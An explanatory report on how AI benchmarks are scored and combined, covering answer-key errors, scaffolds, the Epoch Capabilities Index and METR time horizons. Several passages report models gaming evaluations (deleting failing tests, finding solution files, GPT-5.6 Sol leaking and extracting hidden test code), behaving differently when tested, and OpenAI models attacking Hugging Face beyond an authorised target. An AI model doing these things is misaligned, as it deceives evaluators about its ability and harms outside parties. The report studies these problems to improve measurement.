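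Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so even a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%. Errors are a bigger problem for tests of how well a model judges its own correctness, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. When they used only tasks without known errors, almost every model's self-assessment looked better. Benchmark maintainers release corrected versions, but scores on these can't be compared directly with older ones.

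Weak elicitation is harder to notice, because a low score looks the same whether the fault is in the model or the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

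ARC Prize originally chose a plain scaffold so that every company's models would face the same conditions, but it now publishes results for two scaffolds. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the higher one is closer to what a customer can get from it.

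A tie can be misleading if the models used unequal budgets. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's main index, but Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task, at a cost of $3.26, while Fable used 78,000, at a cost of $7.63. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, also affects scores more with some scaffolds than with others. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard scaffold, but at least 96.7% at every setting with the other scaffold. The maximum-effort run also cost the least of the six runs on the standard scaffold, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner.

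Extra attempts are also a form of budget. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Most of Sol's failures were therefore on tasks it could rarely or never do, and more attempts would have helped only a little. Evaluators can deal with unequal budgets by fixing one in advance or, better, by publishing scores at several.

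A company can also report selectively without inventing any numbers. OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score across effort settings. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's published 99.9% came from the "high" setting, while maximum effort gave 98.6%. The difference is trivial here, but the best of several noisy runs tends to overstate the true score. If six runs have the same true score and a typical chance error of 2 points each, the best will exceed the true score by about 2.5 points on average.

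Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed around the launch. On an internal test of hallucination, Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78% before OpenAI raised it again. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it was correcting the figures to its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a standard error or tell whether 2% and 4.2% differ by more than noise.

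Evaluators can guard against selective reporting by writing down their analysis plan before they see any results and publishing every run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wants companies that revise a score to say what changed in the test.

Models can also get points by cheating. They may search for the answers online, delete a test that their code fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators look for this in transcripts, block internet access where the task doesn't need it, and isolate the environment. They also need a rule for scoring runs in which they catch a model cheating. METR's time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which rule METR applies.

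Isolation can fail badly. In July 2026, OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has since built a test of whether models go beyond the authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes their scores a weaker guide to how they will behave in ordinary use.

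### From MMLU to the tests of 2026

Even a well-run benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% on MMLU in 2025, close to the highest score its faulty questions allow, and companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, stayed useful for longer. By September 2026, the six models in OpenAI's table all scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions.

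Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped create Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025 as a harder replacement. It has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The best score by any model was 13.4% when the exam was released and 44.7% in April 2026, according to Lee. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, but it used tools, which makes its score hard to compare with the earlier ones.

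ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible for frontier models to saturated within months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. Part of that increase came from a change of scaffold. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%.

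The scores OpenAI published in September show which tests still had room for improvement. Models released since then may have raised some of those scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| SRE-Bench | Analysing programs without source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | – |
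| Terminal-Bench Science | Research workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turning known vulnerabilities into attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| AutomationBench | Routine work across business software | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

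Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the traditional recipe for reasoning benchmarks was obsolete. In that recipe, the tasks used only text, took people no more than several hours, and were easy to grade, and human experts did better on them than AI. Epoch AI concluded that a new benchmark must give up at least one of these four conveniences.

Epoch AI's test with the IKEA manual involves more than text. Epoch AI also built a benchmark for longer tasks from Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The part of the game that the benchmark covers takes people 2–4 hours to play. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page reports that frontier models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert players.

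Benchmark designers who choose tasks that are hard to grade can use the judges of existing human contests. In 2025, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with conference prizes, law reviews and short-story competitions. Designers can also drop the requirement that human experts outperform AI on the tasks. One of Epoch AI's own benchmarks consists of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program could check. In other benchmarks, models try to make a program faster or train another model better, and their results can surpass the best human one.

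All four approaches cost more than the old one, and some may not last long. Epoch AI cited ARC-AGI as arguably an example of giving up text-only tasks, and four months later GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark's latest version. Tests that go beyond expert ability seem likely to last longer, because there is nearly always a faster program to write or another unsolved problem to try. But their scores are harder to interpret because there is no human result to compare them with.

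### What a headline score can hide

Most tests of knowledge count correct answers and treat everything else as a failure, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that also measures whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

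hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + unattempted).

The denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, when it could have declined to answer. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol had almost never responded that it did not know an answer. Astra's accuracy was only 4 points higher, so a reader who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

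The firm removed saturated questions from the test in October, so later results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. It also has the highest net score, 67, on a scale that rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which means it guessed on more than half of those it didn't get right. For two of Google's Gemini 4 models, that rate is only 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model.

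On 1,000 such questions, Fable 5.2 would give about 790 correct answers and 120 wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy and a 4% rate would give about 8 wrong ones. The difference matters much more to a nurse looking up a dose than to someone in a pub quiz. The rate currently has a weight of 5% in Artificial Analysis's main index, so a fall from 92% to 51% would add only about two points out of 100.

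An accuracy score also doesn't show how consistent a model is or how serious its mistakes are. The Princeton researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability had improved only marginally. In the simulated customer service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, and the researchers found them only by going through the transcripts. Such a mistake counts the same in an overall accuracy score as an answer in the wrong format.

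### What a report should include

The standards for reporting benchmark results are new and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, for organisations that evaluate language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. The reporting part covers statistical uncertainty and qualified claims. It also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the totals, and to release transcripts.

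The Princeton researchers want the guidance to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They use five runs per task themselves. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how rewording the instructions changes the results. They argue that a system that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work unsupervised.

In its July 2026 guide, which builds on NIST's draft, the International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model's version, the company hosting it, the prompts and settings, and the exact version of the test code. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test.

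Small organisations may not be able to afford all of this, and the International Network does not say which steps they should take first. The easiest first step is probably to report the number of questions, the number of runs, the scaffold and the budget beside every score. This would take one line per benchmark and let readers work out a rough standard error.

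## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Even carefully reported scores can't separate models that are all much too weak or much too strong for the benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both score too high on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, for it to separate them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress from 2023 to 2026.

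If several AI models have taken both an old test and a new one, researchers can use their scores to work out how much harder the new test is. They can then compare a model that took only the old test with a model that took only the new one. Exam boards make similar comparisons between students who sat different papers, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI models, treating each benchmark as a single question.

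### The equation

Ho and colleagues began with a simple assumption. A model scores 0% on a benchmark that is far too hard for it and 100% on one that is far too easy, and in between its score rises in a straight line with its capability. Real scores level off more gradually, so they replaced the straight line with a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>)

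*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the capability of model *m*, and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b* on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, *α*<sub>*b*</sub> (alpha), sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to its own difficulty better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

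Solving the equation for capability gives

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> = *D*<sub>*b*</sub> + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *α*<sub>*b*</sub>,

where *p* is the model's score and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a model that scores 75% has odds of 3 to 1.

### A case with three models

Suppose models A and B took both an easy test and a hard one, while model C took only the easy one. The scores are invented.

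| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| C | 73% | – | 73% |

C has the highest average, but only because it skipped the hard test. The equation corrects for this in a few steps.

1. Someone has to choose the scale. Here A gets 130 and B gets 150.
2. A scored 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is 130. B is 20 points higher and scored 88%. The logarithm of its odds is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, so the slope is 2/20 = 0.1.
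3. B scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 150. A is 20 points lower and scored 2%, and ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.9, so the slope is about 0.2.
4. C scored 73% on the easy test, and ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. C is therefore 1/0.1 = 10 points above that test's difficulty, at 140.
5. On the hard test, C's expected score is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>2</sup>), or about 12%.

C therefore belongs halfway between A and B. The choice in step 1 doesn't affect the expected scores. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. This is why the scale needs two fixed points.

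### From the small case to the published index

The example has five scores and, once the scale is fixed, five unknowns, so the equations fit exactly and no scores are left to test them. Ho and colleagues had 253 unknowns and 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. No set of values reproduces that many scores exactly, so a program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

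The paper set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index puts these two models at 130 and 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 in the paper converts to 125, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced its latest change of method, a switch to a Bayesian model (*Our latest work*). This produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Each AI model's published score is the average of its capability range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions are right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, and every other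 AI model's interval describes its position relative to them.

A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the ends of the curve carry little information. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to 2 index points, and a rise from 93% to 98% to about 13. A small error in a high score therefore changes the index value a lot. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4 implied an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, whereas a score of 95% implied 176, give or take 4. The best models have the most scores near 100%, so their index values depend heavily on the few tests where they still score much lower.

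Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. These include saturated tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, which help to place older models. In the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's makers said they had left out models from before 2023 because the data were too sparse. The *Overview* also says that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and supplied some of its authors, but that Epoch AI has full control of the index.

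The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI tries to offset this by including tests whose results are published regardless of the outcome. It is harder to correct for models that developers have tuned to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that such tuning is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate the gap between them and proprietary models.

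### Scores in late 2026

The table shows selected scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, before the change of method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
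| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 | 155–160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 159–164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The top three models are less than 2 points apart, and their intervals are about 6 points wide. Their order may be less uncertain than this suggests. If the estimated difficulty of a hard test is wrong, the error moves all three scores in the same direction, so the gaps between them may be better known than the scores themselves. One advantage of the Bayesian model is that Epoch AI can use it to compare two models directly.

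Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Sol's score had risen by a point since the September data, although it was the same model. Such shifts are normal because Epoch AI re-estimates all model scores and test difficulties together when new results arrive, and a changed estimate of a test's difficulty affects every model that took it.

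By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee.

An index value means little by itself, but the equation can convert it into expected benchmark scores. A model with an index value of 166 should score about 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's value with those of familiar models. By their estimates, o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

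### Scores by subject

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, as described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in that subject. The general pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for that subject Epoch AI adds 34 more and refits everything together.

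Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, which is the result that would be expected from a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, even though Fable 5.1 has the lower general score. Claude's usual weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general scores.

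These scores can show only that a model is unusually strong or weak in a subject compared with other models, not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each subject, so the two models are always 20 points apart, even if GPT-5 was a much bigger improvement in one subject than in the other.

### Anthropic's own version

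Anthropic runs a version of the index on its own results, which lets it score models it hasn't released. This version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few scores connect them to Epoch AI's public data, so Anthropic's index values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The three-model example shows why weak connections cause trouble. Suppose A had never taken the hard test, and a new model, D, scored 73% on it. B's score of 50% would still put the test's difficulty at 150, but nothing would determine its slope. With a slope of 0.2, D would be at 155, and with a slope of 0.1, it would be at 160. Hundreds of internal benchmarks with few outside results create a similar problem.

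More connections would solve only part of the problem, because a pool of mostly internal tests may also reward different strengths. If Anthropic reported 170 for an unreleased model, that model wouldn't necessarily be 4 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's values are more useful for comparing its own successive models, and the company has checked them for signs that progress is speeding up.

### How much one number captures

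The equation gives each model a single capability. Ho and colleagues knew that models have uneven strengths, but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and it worked fairly well. *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the equation's accuracy, since the program had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities.

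A tougher test of an index is to predict a measure that it doesn't include. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models for which METR had measured a time horizon, fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest. *R*² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks removes some of the noise in each, but weaker evidence that the index measures general ability, because METR's tasks are also computer-based tests and developers train their models for similar work.

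A single capability score can't accurately rank people and models together. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and score close to chance on tests like GPQA, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, therefore replaces the one capability with four. The original index works as well as it does partly because similar tasks are difficult for different language models. It is a poor guide to how close a model with a score of 166 is to a skilled person.

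### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the size of a step depends on the choice of curve. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same number of points as going from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. Nothing about the models shows that these are equal gains in ability. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

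The scale can be stretched without changing any expected score. GPT-4 is at 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 166, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks larger than the step from GPT-5 to Astra. If each index value were replaced with a number that doubles every 5 points, and the equation were rewritten to match, every expected score would stay the same, but the second step would be more than eight times as large as the first. METR's time horizon rose with the index at roughly that rate when Epoch AI launched the index. Benchmark scores alone can't show which scale is right. Epoch AI accepts part of this point, warning that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index.

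Another problem is that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models available at the time. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, and whether a test is saturated depends on current models. Designers also aim new tests at tasks that current models are beginning to do. If progress slowed while new tests became better at separating similar models, score gaps would stay wide, and researchers fitting the index would have to attribute them either to capability or to steeper benchmark slopes. They can distinguish between these only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. That assumption is doubtful, because guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

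New tests can also change which abilities count most in the index. Reasoning models arrived as designers were producing many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills those models are best at. Some of the index's faster rise since 2024 could come from that change in the mix of tests.

These objections weaken rankings much less than they weaken claims about the size of a gain. Stretching the scale can't change which model is ahead, or what score the equation predicts on a given benchmark. Astra therefore scored higher than Sol whatever units are used, but a claim that one release was twice the advance of the last depends on the units. Rankings still depend on which benchmarks are included. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 in software engineering, so an index with enough additional software tests would have put Fable 5.1 first.

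## Measuring capability by the length of human tasks

METR describes a system's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the system will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. METR uses this measure because almost everyone knows roughly how much work fits into an hour, while an index value of 166 means little to anyone who hasn't studied the index.

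Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced their results, argues that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. That would make longer tasks harder for them, and the time experts needed for a task did strongly predict whether a model would succeed.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) treat the method as an application of item response theory that ties ability to human time. The Lexile Framework, an older scale for reading, also connects an abstract ability score to something people can interpret. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure has a natural unit, but METR can use only tasks whose length someone has measured or estimated.

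### Timing people and running the systems

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks include looking up a fact, implementing a function and training a classifier. In the suite that METR used for most of 2026, the shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

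METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people on its tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5.

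People typically make about four attempts at a task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

To test an AI system, METR tunes the setup on separate practice tasks, then runs the system about six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens or time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and check whether the token limit was too low. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because the testing software breaks or the tasks need repairs.

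### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR now has a length for every task and a set of passes and fails for every system. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the two:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. The left side is the log-odds, which also appears in the equation for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The base-2 logarithm on the right rises by one whenever *t* doubles, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by *b*. Fitting finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed passes and fails most likely.

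At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = *a*/*b*. Suppose the 50% horizon is 240 minutes and *b* is 0.6. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Each halving of the task's length raises the log-odds by *b*, so reaching 80% takes 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings. Dividing 240 minutes by 2<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 5, gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes.

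| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The slope matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliable results. If the 50% horizon is four hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 92 minutes, while a slope of 0.4 gives only 22 minutes. (METR's technical notes use the natural logarithm of task length, so a slope of 0.6 here is about 0.87 there, but the horizons are the same.) In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon at only a little over one hour.

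Even an 80% success rate is too low for many uses. In the example, the curve implies a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the estimate.

Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample. The interval is wide if the horizon varies a lot between samples.

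### How to read a time horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, partly because they can often write a program in one go and look up less, but a system with a two-hour horizon could also run all day without achieving anything.

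An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do a full day of someone's job. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can check. Even in software, METR's professionals come to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Suppose a repair takes a contractor eight hours, most of them spent learning how the program works, and takes the engineer who maintains it one hour. An AI system that does the repair has done an eight-hour task by METR's measure but saved that engineer only an hour.

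The 50% is also easy to misunderstand, because it is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again after a failure would have been pointless on many tasks. A user who knew which kinds of task GPT-5 could do would get much better results than one who chose tasks by length alone.

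A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### Longer tasks and wider margins

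Using its first suite of 170 tasks, METR found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a larger version, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The new suite has 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

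METR then tested some of the same models again. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5 (3–10) | 4 (2–7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

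Every new estimate is within the old interval, but horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. This makes progress look faster, with the doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 days to 131 although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Its new testing software made a smaller difference, though GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better with the old software.

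Adding more long tasks made the horizon estimates for the best models more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had times from people for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. The best models already succeeded on most shorter tasks, so their horizons depended heavily on those estimated times.

The error margins soon widened again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon at 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally because the task suite was nearly saturated.

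In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Fitting the curve to find where success falls to 50% requires tasks on both sides of that point. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, few of the test tasks are above that point, so the result on any one of them can move the curve a long way. If a model passed every task, the results would show that its horizon was long but not how long.

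### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A month later, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three results.

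| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

How METR scores cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds without cheating in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the four attempts. With a 30% success rate, the fitted curve has already fallen below 50% at this task length, while with a 70% rate it reaches 50% only at some greater length, where the suite may have no tasks. A horizon of 270 hours is about nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

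Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success is clearly too generous, since finding the answer file takes much less skill than solving the problem. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, which leaves out trials where the model wasn't attempting the task, favours discarding the attempts. But discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and with an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

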